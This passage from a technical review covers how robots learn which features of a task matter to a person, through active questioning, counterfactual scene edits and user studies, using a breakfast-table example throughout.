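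The arm then has to build the arrangement. A planning program chooses the grasp and the path together, aiming for a short path, no collisions, and fingertips close to the object on opposing sides. Once the objects are in place, the robot looks at the scene again and computes the features from where they ended up. It pairs the teacher's answer with those features, not the ones it planned. If the robot meant to leave a cube hanging half off another and it landed squarely on top, the teacher's yes is still correct for the scene on the table, though it may teach the robot less than the planned arrangement would have.

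### What the trials found

The large experiment took place entirely in simulation. The robot learned "upright", "on" and "close" from one positive example each and then asked 20 questions, which a scripted teacher answered correctly. Kulick and colleagues ran this 1,000 times for each criterion and for a robot that asked about random scenes. After every question, they tested what the robot had learned on 5,000 random scenes.

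Both criteria beat random questions for all three relations, and their results varied less from run to run. The global criterion did somewhat better than the local one overall, but it started slowly on "close", probably because the set of reference scenes was too small. It also got worse at "upright" after 17 questions, which Kulick and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They treat the results as a baseline and expect slightly different ones with a human teacher.

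A real robot arm also ran the procedure, with a person answering its questions. In the one example trial reported, the robot learned "on". The classification rate improved, though more slowly than in simulation. The grasps were imperfect, the planner kept the hand clear of other objects, so the robot put things down slightly off target, and the depth camera added further errors.

The size of the hand caused a worse problem. At some point the most informative scene had two cylinders right next to each other, and the hand could not place them that close. The robot built a different scene and got an answer about that one, so it was still uncertain about the intended scene and tried several more times to build nearly the same thing. Learning slowed after the seventh scene. The simulator had checked that the arrangement would stand up, but not that the hand could build it. A robot could avoid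 this loop by including its hand in the simulation, or by dropping a scene from the pool after a failed attempt.

In a final simulated experiment, the robot learned the relation "inside" from 10, 20 or 30 questions, then used it to plan how to clear a table by putting balls in one tray and boxes in another. Over 30 runs per condition, robots that chose their questions with the local criterion earned significantly higher rewards than robots that asked at random. Robots with a hand-written definition of "inside" did better still.

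### A relation and a finished table

Kulick and colleagues' trial is the most literal version of the method in this report, because the robot physically rearranges objects and a person says yes or no to the result. It differs from a variant query in two ways.

The teacher answers a question about a word, such as whether one cube is "on" another. Nearly everyone would agree on the answer, and a script can supply it. But whether the breakfast table is still ready without the spoon depends on the woman. A learned relation can later become part of a goal, as "inside" did in the tray task, but the robot does not learn from the teaching which relations she wants.

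The robot also draws each scene from the pool instead of editing one shown goal, so a scene may differ from the original example in position, size and angle all at once. Such scenes are fine for finding the boundary of "on", but a single "no" does not show which difference caused it. To ask variant queries with the same equipment, the robot would have to limit its pool to scenes that match the photograph except in the features it wants to test, and ask whether the result still counts as success.

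### Questions along the way

A robot can build a scene over several steps and ask questions along the way. In *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning*, Li and Silver (2023) let a simulated robot carry out a sequence of actions and ask questions at each state it passed through. A typical question was "Is On(block1, block2) true?" A script, rather than a person, answered the questions without errors.

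In the simplest environment, the robot has to learn when a block "covers" a target region. The hard cases are partial overlaps. Every block starts away from every target, so the robot has to create these overlaps by choosing its grasp and landing spot carefully. It simulates many possible sequences of actions, adds up its uncertainty about all the relations in every state along each sequence, and carries out the sequence with the highest total. In each state, it asks about every relation whose entropy is above 0.05, which roughly means it asks unless it is 99% sure.

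Li and Silver tested this in three environments, over 1,000 actions each and with ten random seeds. The robot solved about as many new tasks as one that asked about everything in every state, with far fewer questions. It also did much better than a robot that asked in the same way but moved at random, so seeking out the hard cases helped. In the simplest environment, 84.4% of its questions concerned "covers", and few concerned holding a block or having an empty hand.

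The robot had a simulator that matched its world exactly, and the expert periodically reset the world in case the robot had got stuck. Both assumptions would be hard to meet in a kitchen.

### Letting a simulator do the arranging

In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021), Bobu, Paxton and colleagues used a simulator instead of the robot arm to arrange objects for each question. The simulator placed two objects, and the teacher labeled the scene 1 if it showed the concept and 0 if it did not. They tested nine spatial concepts, including "near", "above" and "upright". In the experiments, a simulated human gave the labels.

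Labeling simulated scenes is fast. In the paper's measurements, an expert user could label 100 scenes in two minutes but needed ten minutes to arrange 100 scenes in the simulator. The learned concepts reached about 80% accuracy after 500 labels, which took ten minutes. If a real arm needed a minute to build each scene, the same 500 questions would take more than eight hours.

Simulated scenes are easy to generate, but most random ones make uninformative questions. For seven of the nine concepts, random placement produced on average only 0.08 positive scenes for every negative one. The chance of a yes is then about 7%, and by the formula for information gain such a question provides less than 0.4 bits. Bobu and colleagues therefore mixed random scenes with two other kinds. Some were scenes the current model was uncertain about. Others were close to variants, made by taking a scene with the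 rarer label, usually positive, and changing it slightly. This helped most when there were few labels. The changes are random noise, though, so the robot does not choose which feature to test.

The robot asked about features in words, with questions such as "Does the size of the objects matter?" Three such questions sped up learning for all nine concepts, because the robot could leave whole groups of measurements out of its model.

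The teacher's mistakes also matter. When Bobu and colleagues flipped labels at random, their method worked reasonably well with 1–10% of the labels wrong but badly with 25% wrong. The error rate in Peng and colleagues' experiment was between 10% and 25%. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test concepts taught by real people, and that random flips may poorly represent the mistakes people make.

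A real arm was used at the end, after the questions were over. Given a learned concept, it searched for the placement that best satisfied the concept and moved an object there, sometimes making it collide with the other object.

| System | What produced the scenes | Question to the teacher | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARVIN | the program, as descriptions | Does this object belong to the concept? | a trainer |
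| Kulick and colleagues, main experiment | a simulator | Does the relation hold here? | a script |
| Kulick and colleagues, robot trial | a real arm | Does the relation hold here? | a person |
| Li and Silver | a simulated robot's actions | Is this relation true now? | a script |
| Bobu and colleagues | a simulator | Does this scene show the concept? | a simulated human |

Only one row combines a real arm with a person, and its evidence is a single example trial.

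### What an arm can do to a breakfast table

In the kitchen, the number of movements matters as well as the number of questions. Suppose each change to the table takes one movement. If the robot makes six single edits and restores the photographed table after each, it needs twelve movements. If it instead leaves the changes she accepts in place and undoes only those she refuses, it needs six movements plus one per refusal. Under the relevance-set rule, her answers are just as informative, because an accepted change cannot affect a later answer. Changing all six features at once can save her five questions but still takes six movements.

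Some changes take more than one movement. The cloth lies under the mug, so the robot has to lift the mug off, move the cloth and put the mug back. It can't repaint a mug, so it can ask about green only if there is a green one in the cupboard, whereas an edited photograph can show the mug in any color.

Some features also cannot change alone, a difficulty that CONFUCIUS had to handle in its logical descriptions. If two blocks are red, they also have the same colour. Replacing one with a blue block changes its colour and breaks the match, while replacing both with blue blocks keeps the match but changes both colours. No arrangement violates exactly one of the three statements (the first block is red, the second block is red, and their colours match), so the robot has to compare her answers to several arrangements to find out which of them she cares about.

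The robot can also make errors when it arranges the objects. If it sets the green mug down half off the cloth, a yes under the relevance-set rule still means that neither change matters, but a no could be a response to the colour or to the mug touching the wood. The robot should therefore check the table with its camera before it calls her, as Kulick and colleagues' robot did before it recorded an answer, and move the mug fully onto the cloth if it can.

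Some variants are a bad idea to build. The question that revealed the upright-or-lidded rule needs an open mug of coffee on its side, and building that would spill coffee on the table she is trying to protect. The robot could instead use an empty mug and ask her to imagine it full, or show her a picture.

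## How can a robot's own failure tell it which change to ask about?

So far the robot has chosen its questions by calculating what it doesn't yet know, but it can also wait until something goes wrong. If the breakfast robot lays the table well for a month and then knocks the mug over on the first day the mug is green, it has good reason to ask about colour next, although a new tablecloth or low morning sun could equally have caused the failure.

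Peng and colleagues built their method on this idea. In their glass-mug example, the robot crashes into the coffee table on its way to the mug. The owner can't tell from the crash alone whether the cause was the glass, the coffee table or the place where the mug stands. A second video would help if it showed the robot successfully fetching a ceramic mug, with everything else unchanged.

To make that second video, the system needs to know the right movements for this room, and the robot's policy did not produce them. So the owner demonstrates the task once in the scene where the robot failed. The system then alters the scene and runs the robot's unchanged policy in each altered version, looking for the smallest change that makes the policy act as the owner did. It then asks about the feature it changed in that version.

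### From a picture to a list and back

A program can't change a mug's material in a picture unless it knows which part of the picture is the mug. Peng and colleagues assume a mapping, Φ, that turns a camera image *s* into a list with one block of digits for each feature of each object. A block has a 1 at the value the object has and 0 everywhere else. With the colours in the order red, green, blue, yellow, a scene with a red goal object and a blue *distractor* (an extra object that the task does not call for) becomes

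Φ(s) = ( 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 )

An object is absent if all its blocks contain only zeros. The scene editor, *f*, changes this list. It turns the distractor yellow by moving the 1 in the second block to the last position, and removes the distractor by setting that block to zeros. It can also add an object by putting a 1 in an empty block.

A second mapping, Φ⁻¹, turns the altered list back into an image. The list leaves out the background, the lighting and everything else that has no block, so Φ⁻¹ also needs the original image to fill those in. If Δφ stands for the change, the whole edit is

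s′ = Φ⁻¹( f(Φ(s), Δφ), s )

### The smallest edit that repairs the behaviour

Let s₀ be the starting scene in which the robot failed and s₀ᶜᶠ an edited version of it. The owner's actions in the demonstration are aₜʰ, one for each time step *t*, and the policy's actions from the edited scene are aₜᶜᶠ. The system looks for the change Δφ that

minimises the number of blocks in which Φ(s₀) and Φ(s₀ᶜᶠ) differ,

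subject to | aₜᶜᶠ − aₜʰ | < ε at every time step *t*

where ε is a tolerance. The first line keeps the edit small. The second requires the policy to move as the owner moved, and makes no mention of whether the robot reaches the mug.

Suppose that the list for the living room covers the mug's material, the coffee table's colour and presence, and a cat. The search might go like this:

| Edit to the scene | What the unchanged policy does | Blocks changed | Close to the demonstration? |
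|---|---|---|---|
| none | crashes into the coffee table | 0 | no |
| cat removed | crashes into the coffee table | 1 | no |
| brown table becomes white | crashes into the coffee table | 1 | no |
| coffee table removed | drives straight to the mug | 1 | no |
| glass mug becomes ceramic | goes round the table to the mug | 1 | yes |
| glass mug becomes metal | goes round the table to the mug | 1 | yes |

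Without the coffee table, the robot would get the mug, but its actions would differ from those of the owner, who had walked around the table, so the system rejects the edit. The ceramic and metal versions tie, which is harmless because both identify the material. Ties between different features are more of a problem. If the policy can handle a glass mug or a white table but not both at once, changing either one fixes the failure, and the system may report only one of them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no unique answer, so they show the person both videos and the suggested feature so that the person can check the diagnosis.

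Comparing actions can also rule out the right answer. Suppose the owner walks round the left side of the coffee table and the policy, given a ceramic mug, goes round the right. Even though the glass caused the failure, no change to the material will satisfy the constraint. Peng and colleagues use the absolute difference between actions at each step as a natural default, and suggest that other measures could compare whole trajectories. Some of these would allow for a robot taking the same route more slowly, but a different route would still count as a mismatch.

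### Birds and video games

Peng and colleagues adapted the objective from research on image classifiers. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) wanted to explain why a program gives a photograph one label instead of another. They took a photograph that the program labelled Crested Auklet and another that it labelled Red Faced Cormorant, and looked for the fewest regions they could replace in the first with regions from the second to change its label. In this pair, the region was the beak. They called this search the *minimum-edit counterfactual problem*.

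The classifier divides each image into a grid of cells, and any cell of one image can replace any cell of the other. A 16 × 16 grid therefore allows 256 × 256 = 65,536 single replacements, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each further replacement. So Goyal and colleagues made the best single replacement, then the next best, until the label changed. They also tried gradient descent in place of this search. It allows fractional replacements and adjusts them step by step to make the other label more probable. In about 80% of cases on the bird photographs, it gave the same answer as trying every replacement.

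Copying regions between photographs can produce odd pictures, since two birds rarely hold the same pose. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) let one region replace another only if both show the same part of the object. Their method ran about ten times faster than a competing one.

Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, applied the idea to agents that play video games. Given a frame, they looked for the smallest change that would make the agent choose a different action, and used a neural network to draw the changed frame. In one example, from Seaquest, a new enemy on the left makes the agent turn its submarine around and fire. Another generated frame from the same game contained two submarines, which never happens in the real game.

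A longer version of the work, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), tested whether such frames help non-experts. One of two Space Invaders agents could not see its own ship. Both scored about the same, and people could not pick out the flawed one by watching them play. Participants identified it more effectively with the altered frames than with similar frames from real games or with no explanation. The paper also warns against judging an altered frame by how strongly the agent now prefers the new action, because that preference can be high even when no person would accept the picture as the game or when the changes are too faint to see.

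Peng and colleagues avoid faint changes by editing only named features, so a person can talk about every edit. They also use a whole demonstration as the target, in place of a different label or action. Their edited scenes therefore show what would make the agent do what the person wanted, whereas Olson's frames show what would make an agent do something else.

### Three simulated worlds

The method ran in three simulated environments. In 2D Navigation, a white agent has to reach a coloured goal within 20 steps. In Minigrid, the agent has 35 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk through it to the goal. In VIMA, a robot arm picks up one object and places it on another. The last column below is calculated from the other columns, counting every object as either absent or present with some value.

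| Environment | Objects on the list | Features of each | Values | Scenes the list can describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Navigation | goal, distractor | colour | 4 colours | 25 |
| Minigrid | key, door, goal, distractor | colour | 4 colours | about 600 |
| VIMA | object to move, goal, two distractors | shape, colour | 29 shapes, 81 colours | about 30 trillion |

In all three, the policy learned on scenes without distractors and was then tested in a changed one, where an object had a new colour or shape or a distractor had appeared. For both kinds of change, Peng and colleagues made some versions that should matter to the user and others that should not. For example, a new goal colour should matter to someone who asked for the yellow goal, but not to someone who asked the agent to go to any goal. A fifth kind of test changed something outside the list, such as putting the goal in the bottom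 left corner when it had always been in the bottom right during training.

A scripted demonstrator, not the participants, gave the correct demonstration in these experiments. In a home, the owner would have to give it, and a person's movements would match the policy's less closely than a script's.

### What the person is asked

A failure leads to three requests to the person. They first say whether the robot succeeded, which is a label query about what actually happened. If it failed, they demonstrate the task. They then see the failed run beside the repaired one and say whether the feature that differs should matter. For the glass mug, Peng and colleagues phrase this last question as "should the mug being made of glass impact the task?"

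The last request is a feature query with a pair of videos attached. The altered scene is a starting scene, meant to show what the policy reacts to. The robot does not ask the owner whether a room with a ceramic mug in it would count as success. The next section covers how much the videos helped the participants in the experiment.

A feature can matter to the goal itself or only to how the robot reaches it. Peng and colleagues call a feature relevant if it affects the behaviour the person wants, so in their tests a distractor that stands in the agent's way counts as relevant, even though it changes only the route and not the goal state. When the owner says that glass matters, she may mean that she doesn't regard the glass object as a mug, in which case the robot should look for a different object. Or she may mean that it is a mug but needs a gentle grip, in which case the robot should still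 fetch it.

The robot could separate the two with a variant query, showing the owner a finished result with the glass mug in it and asking whether it still counts. The picture has to include the value that caused the failure, not the one that repaired it. Suppose the breakfast robot fails with a green mug and the smallest edit that fixes the failure turns the mug red. A picture of the finished table with a red mug is the woman's own photograph, so she will certainly say yes. The robot has to show her the finished table with the green mug instead. If she accepts it, the policy needs to learn to handle green mugs, and if she refuses, the robot was reaching for the wrong mug.

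In an earlier workshop paper, *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, people judged whether a robot had misunderstood the goal or had understood it but not known how to reach it. They saw a masked image that showed how the policy was representing the task, instead of an altered scene. This judgment is enough to choose what kind of training the robot needs, but it doesn't lead to a question about a particular feature.

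The robot asks a question only after a failure. If its policy handles red and green mugs equally well, it has no reason to ask about colour, even if the woman cares a great deal about it. It asks about colour only after it sets out the wrong mug and she objects.

### When the cause is not on the list

The method needs somebody to list the features that can vary. Peng and colleagues assume that the list includes some of the features that affect the policy, though not necessarily all. They consider this reasonable for navigation and for moving objects, where the cause of a failure is often an object's shape or colour. If no edit repairs the behaviour, the system has no feature to suggest. In the experiment, participants who saw no valid edit could answer "none", meaning that the cause was not on the list. This was the correct answer for the moved goal.

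Adding position to the list would not work. If the system moved the goal from the bottom left back to the bottom right, where it always stood in training, the policy would head for the bottom right. The person had demonstrated a path to the bottom left, so the actions would still not match. The constraint can detect a feature only if changing it leaves the correct movements the same. For a laid table, it therefore cannot detect the mug's place or the direction of its handle, which may well be what the woman cares about most.

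If the list of edits omits the real cause, the system can also make a wrong diagnosis instead of none. With all four objects present, VIMA allows 4 × (28 + 80) = 432 edits that change one feature. If each had a one in a thousand chance of matching the demonstration by accident, the chance of at least one match would be about 35%. After such a match, the system would ask about a feature that had nothing to do with the failure. The person's answer would still describe her preferences accurately, but training the robot on that feature would not fix the failure. A longer list is more likely to include the cause, but it also produces more accidental matches.

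Several later methods start without a fixed list of features. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model proposes features of a tool that might affect a task. For a toy hockey stick that pulls a puck within reach, these include the length of the shaft and the angle of the blade. An editor then produces sticks that differ in one feature at a time, and a simulated robot tries each one. The shaft's length and the blade's angle had strong effects, and the blade's width had almost none.

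The language model missed about 4% of the features that mattered. When no suggested tool works, the system prompts the model for more features and starts again, but no later step can recover a feature the model never proposes. The system doesn't ask users anything, because whether a stick reaches the puck depends on physics, unlike whether a spoon belongs on the breakfast table.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a failure to detect that the robot's list of features is incomplete. The robot computes the best movement under its current estimate of what the person wants and compares it with the person's demonstration. If the two differ, a language model receives both, names the feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to measure it. For example, if the robot carries a coffee cup straight over a laptop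 and the person carried it around, the model might propose the distance to the laptop. The robot then estimates how much the person cares about the new feature and repeats the process until it can account for the demonstration. This method needs no scene editor, and it directly finds features that matter to the person, while the minimum edit finds features that affect the policy. In the simulated tests, however, a program judged whether the robot's movement was close enough, using the true features that the robot was trying to discover.

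The cue can also come from a change in the person's own behaviour. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), a person throws away a can in two scenes but moves differently in the second, where there is a laptop. The instruction does not explain the difference, so a language model lists preferences that could, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability. The robot adopts the likeliest preference if the entropy of these probabilities is low, and otherwise asks the person in words. It may need to ask, for example, which object is the person's favourite, because the language model cannot guess that.

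Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, look for the features inside the policy. They break its internal activity into many components and interpret each one by comparing it with the robot's position, movement and surroundings, and by turning it up or down to see how the robot's actions change. The components helped to detect and explain failures in simulation and on a physical robot. Nobody has to guess in advance what the policy might react to, but the system needs access to the policy's internals, and a component is useful for asking the owner a question only if it corresponds to something they would recognise.

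### Editing a real room

The second assumption is that the system has a working editor. Peng and colleagues defend it by pointing to better simulators and to programs that edit images from written instructions, but they concede that a cluttered home may be hard to reduce to a list. One good picture is also not enough, because their method compares the policy with the demonstration at every time step. The system must run the policy from the edited scene to the end, and each movement changes what the camera sees next. A simulator produces these new views automatically. With a single edited photograph of a real room, the system can get only the policy's first action.

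In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predict a policy's failures using only the first image of a task. They edit real camera images from the start of a task, for example by adding a person beside the table, and measure how far the policy's internal representation of the edited image is from its representations of ordinary images. They expect failure to be more likely as this distance grows. They compared their predictions with more than 500 trials on real robots under twelve altered conditions. The predicted and actual success rates differed on average by 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other.

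The trials also show how hard it is to guess which conditions belong on a list. Changing the table height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made almost no difference. People still chose the twelve conditions. The method predicts that a condition will cause failures, but it doesn't show which edit would fix a particular failure.

*ACTER* (2024) goes back a limited number of steps from a failure and searches for a different sequence of actions that would have avoided it. It needs no scene editor because it changes only the robot's past actions. The person can define what counts as failure, such as a car driving faster than they like. The result shows what the robot should have done, but it contains no altered feature to ask about.

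### The cost of searching

The search relied on information that a real robot would not have. Peng and colleagues say that their program had privileged access to the ordering of the objects and then tried every value by brute force. Brute force is feasible for the 25 scenes of 2D Navigation. In VIMA, trying all 432 single edits would take about seven minutes at one second per run. If none worked, trying the roughly 79,000 pairs would take about another 22 hours before the robot could ask its question.

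They did use one shortcut, first testing whether an object's presence affects the policy at all. If removing either distractor changes nothing, the program can skip both and try only the 216 single edits to the other two objects. They also suggest learning from earlier tasks which features tend to cause failures, or replacing the search with gradient descent, as Goyal and colleagues did. Gradient descent would normally require access to the policy's internals, which their current method doesn't need.

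Another option is to search for disruptive changes before anything fails, when nobody is waiting. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) generates many visual changes that preserve the task, checks which of them disturb a trained policy's actions, and uses those to choose new training examples. The paper also notes that it is hard to settle in advance which changes are harmless. A shadow may be irrelevant at one moment and crucial at the next, when it shows the robot how an object is lying. The woman could truthfully say that shadows on the breakfast table don't matter to her, but a robot that learned to ignore them might misjudge where the mug is.

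## Is it easier for people to judge a variant or to name the feature?

Once the robot has a feature in mind, it can show the woman a picture of her breakfast table with a green mug and ask whether the table is still ready. Or it can just ask, "Does the colour of the mug matter?" She can answer either question with a yes or a no, but they require different kinds of judgment.

A user shown a picture looks at one table and decides whether she would accept it. If the robot instead asks her whether colour matters, she has to think of the mugs it might put out, decide whether she would reject any of them, and give one answer. She may say that colour matters because she likes the red mug best, although she would happily drink from the green one. Or she may say it doesn't while thinking only of the mugs in her cupboard. But her answer to this question covers every colour at once, and the robot doesn't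 have to make a picture.

### Three kinds of question

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) describes three kinds of question a robot can ask its teacher. In a *label query*, the robot carries out a movement and asks whether it did the task correctly. In a *demonstration query*, it sets up a new situation, for example by moving its hand to an unusual starting position, and asks the teacher to show the task from there. In a *feature query*, it asks about one aspect of the task in general, such as whether the height of the bottle matters when pouring. A variant query is a label query about a finished arrangement in which the robot has deliberately changed something.

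Each kind of query has a weakness. A "no" to a label query rejects the whole movement, even if only one part of it went wrong. A variant with a single change largely avoids this, because the robot knows what it changed. With a demonstration query, the robot has less control because it sets only the conditions and the teacher produces the movement. A feature query works only if the robot and the teacher understand the feature in the same way. A program that sorts documents can ask whether a particular word indicates a topic, which anyone can understand. But a robot may represent a task by the angle of its hand about some axis, which few people could discuss. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the robot should then move its hand through several angles while it asks.

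Simulations can measure how much each kind of answer helps the robot, but not how hard the questions are for a person. Bobu and colleagues found that feature questions helped, and that examples chosen to include enough positive cases taught most concepts much better than labels for random scenes. In *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova built a learner that could mix feature questions with requests for examples and labels. Every way of mixing them beat asking only for examples or only for labels.

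### What people ask when they are the learners

Cakmak and Thomaz expected people to find it easy to answer the kinds of question that people themselves ask, so in their first experiment people were the learners. Twelve participants watched two short videos of each of four tasks, asked an experimenter at least three questions about each task, and then performed it twice from new starting arrangements. In two of the tasks, the goal was a finished arrangement, either coloured circles stacked into a "sandwich" or all the blue objects sorted into a yellow bin, like laundry. The other two were about movements, such as shaking salt. Plain blocks and circles stood in for the real objects so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about sandwiches.

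Participants asked an average of 41 questions each in about 25 minutes. Of these, 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were demonstration queries. The feature queries took four forms, illustrated here with the breakfast table.

| Form | Example | Share of feature queries |
|---|---|---|
| Must it have this value? | Does the mug have to be red? | 35% |
| Does the feature matter? | Does the mug's colour matter? | 28% |
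| May it have that value? | Can the mug be green? | 27% |
| Which values may it have? | What colours can the mug be? | 10% |

Questions like "Can the mug be green?" ask in words nearly what a variant query asks with a picture. They make up 27% of the feature queries, or about 22% of all the questions. The preference for feature queries is therefore partly a preference for asking about particular values, so their 82% share is weaker evidence against variants than it seems.

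In 59% of the feature queries, participants also pointed, gestured, held something up or acted out the value to make their meaning clear. When learning a movement, they acted out the value in 41% of cases, for example by lowering a block without tilting it. When learning a goal, they did so in only 15% of cases and more often pointed at an object or held it up. So people rarely built an altered version of a finished arrangement in order to ask about it. Building one takes effort, though, and a robot that can edit a photograph instead has less reason to avoid altered versions.

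The experimenters told participants not to ask what the tasks were for, because nobody could explain a purpose to a robot. That was reasonable in 2012, but in the kitchen "What is the cloth for?" might be the best question. If the woman replies that it protects the wood, a robot with a current language model could work out that a white cloth will do and bare wood won't.

### Answering a robot

In the second experiment, 18 people taught three skills to Simon, a humanoid robot. They demonstrated each skill twice by guiding its arm, and then Simon asked two questions. For pouring cereal, it asked label queries ("Can I pour cereal like this?"). For adding salt, it asked for demonstrations from new starting positions. For pouring soda, it asked feature queries, such as "Can I pour at different heights?", and moved the bottle through several heights as it spoke.

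At the end, participants ranked the three kinds of question. The table gives the votes and the average times.

| | Label (cereal) | Demonstration (salt) | Feature (soda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Votes for easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Votes for hardest to answer | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Seconds for the robot to ask | 14.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Seconds for the person to answer | 3.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |

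Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant (p = 0.001). That ranking has some practical importance because earlier studies found that people sometimes ignore a robot's questions, particularly ones they think are bad. The ranking for ease leaned towards label queries, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance among 18 people (p = 0.21).

The difference in answer times is smaller than it seems. Several participants, none of them native English speakers, did not understand a feature query until the experimenter repeated it. Without those cases, feature queries took an average of 4.1 seconds to answer, close to the 3.3 seconds for label queries. Asking and answering together took about 17 seconds for both kinds. But the label queries were slow only because the robot had to carry out the whole movement first. If the robot instead shows the woman a picture it prepared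 while she was asleep, asking takes a second or two.

It is hard to attribute these results to the kind of question, because label queries were always paired with the cereal task and feature queries with the soda task. A difference between the tasks could therefore look like a difference between the questions. Cakmak and Thomaz also wrote the questions in advance. In one label query, Simon tipped the cereal box too early, and one participant called the answer obvious. Such an obvious question may have made label queries seem easier, and also less smart. The feature queries weren't purely verbal, since the robot showed several values as it asked.

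Participants' comments on their answers may be more useful than the rankings. One could not give a yes or no about pouring from different heights, because "it depended". Another said yes to a way of pouring cereal but later explained in the questionnaire that it would only work with a full box. So a yes-or-no answer to either kind of question can hide a condition. After a variant query, the robot at least has the particular case that the person judged, and it can record that the box was full.

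Cakmak and Thomaz recommend feature queries as the main type, with label queries as a good alternative that is easier for robots to produce. They also suggest that robots learn to interpret answers such as "sometimes".

One label query shows what a feature question could miss. Simon poured cereal from a valid direction that no participant had used, probably because the arm was difficult to guide there. The teachers would have been unlikely to demonstrate it, but they could judge it once they saw it.

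### Choosing the relevant features without help

Peng and colleagues ran a small pilot to check whether people need help identifying the features that matter. Five people each looked at five tasks in VIMA, the simulated world with the robot arm, and tried to pick out those features without seeing any altered scenes. None did better than random guessing.

They made two opposite mistakes. Two of them listed too many features. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", where only the two shapes mattered, they added the colours because they weren't sure how colour would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they chose the pan's colour but left out its shape. The object in front of them was a pan, and they did not consider that the robot might later face a blue bowl.

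The two mistakes call for different remedies. The people who listed too much were unsure about the policy, which they had no way of knowing, and might have answered better if asked only about their own wishes. The people who listed too little had not imagined the alternatives, and seeing a variant with a blue bowl would have given them one. The woman in the kitchen may never mention the cloth unless someone asks, because there has always been one.

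Five people is a very small sample, and the test was hard because the score depended on finding the whole set of relevant features. With four features there are 16 possible sets, and a person who judges each feature correctly 80% of the time gets the whole set right only 41% of the time.

Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2018), in *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, found that people were much better at naming features. Their robot had to sort groceries into produce, snacks, cans and jars, and drinks. It had 84 measurements to choose from, including an object's colour, size and weight and the positions of the robot's joints. Thirty people were split into three groups of ten. One group picked the useful features from a list, one crossed out the useless ones, and one chose three example objects for each class, from which a program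 inferred the features.

Bullard and colleagues found that naming features directly worked best as long as the features were intuitive. They had expected choosing examples to work better, because people might find a robot's measurements unintuitive. With only 12 training examples, a robot that used the features people chose classified new objects more accurately than one that used features chosen by computer, and with 100 examples it did about as well. Starting from a person's examples gave the best results only when there was plenty of training data. In three further tasks, people picked useful features only when they understood what the features meant.

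These participants may have done better than the five in the pilot for several reasons. Everyone knows how to tell a drink from an apple, so they didn't have to guess how the robot worked. A good but incomplete list can also help a classifier, whereas the pilot scored the list as a whole. And the groceries were on a table in front of them, with several kinds of object in each class, so they could see how snacks vary instead of imagining it. If that last difference matters most, variants and feature questions work best together, with a few altered examples in view while the robot asks about the feature.

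### Twenty people and a second video

In the main study, Peng and colleagues recruited 20 people, two of whom had worked with machine learning. The researchers introduced each simulated world, explained its features and gave an example of each type of change. Each participant then saw 12 tasks in which the robot failed, three in 2D Navigation, three in Minigrid and six in VIMA, for a total of 240 responses across all participants.

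For each task, participants said what had caused the failure and whether it should matter, once after watching the failed run and again after watching the repaired one.

With the second video, people identified the cause significantly more often in all three worlds (p < 0.001 in each). The gain was largest in VIMA, which has far more shapes and colours to consider. These results strongly support showing people a controlled contrast, but several details of the study's design affect how much they prove.

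Peng and colleagues call the experiment between-subject, which normally means that each person takes part in only one condition, but they describe the same person answering before and after the second video. The number of responses doesn't settle which design they used, since 20 people and 12 tasks make 240 pairs, but two answers for each pair would make 480. If each person did answer twice, some of the improvement could come from having a second try at the task. A control group that watched the same failure twice would measure that effect.

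The chi-squared test assumes that every answer is independent, but answers from one person usually resemble each other because some people are better at the task or more careful. If answers from the same person correlated at 0.2, for instance, 240 answers would give about as much information for estimating an average as 75 independent ones. In a before-and-after comparison, the correlation can instead make the difference easier to detect, if the test pairs each person's answers. With p-values this small in three worlds, the improvement is probably real, but its exact size is less certain.

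The second videos were also better than a household robot could count on, because they relied on a scripted demonstrator (the paper calls it an oracle) rather than a real owner. When the edit is right, the two videos differ in exactly the feature that caused the failure, so participants could find the cause by spotting the difference, without understanding the policy. That is the purpose of the method, but it is little evidence that participants could judge what matters to them.

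The evidence on that judgement is that participants correctly rejected 79% of relevant changes. Eight of the 12 tasks involved a feature that could either matter or not, and the researchers made it matter in about half of those. The figure therefore comes from roughly 80 answers, four from each person. Even if those answers were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 88%.

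Peng and colleagues don't give the matching rate for changes that did not matter, so we can't tell how often people reject a harmless change. That mistake would make the breakfast robot wait for a red mug it doesn't need. People judged relevance both before and after the second video, but Peng and colleagues compare the two conditions only on the cause of the failure. We therefore can't tell whether seeing the altered scene helped people say what should matter.

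### Watching the robot or hearing the feature's name

Merker and colleagues tested a different way of communicating a feature, this time with a real robot arm. Twelve people taught it to carry a mug across a table. The experimenters first told them all four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. The robot had already learned from earlier demonstrations that neglected one of these objectives, and each participant gave three new demonstrations to correct it.

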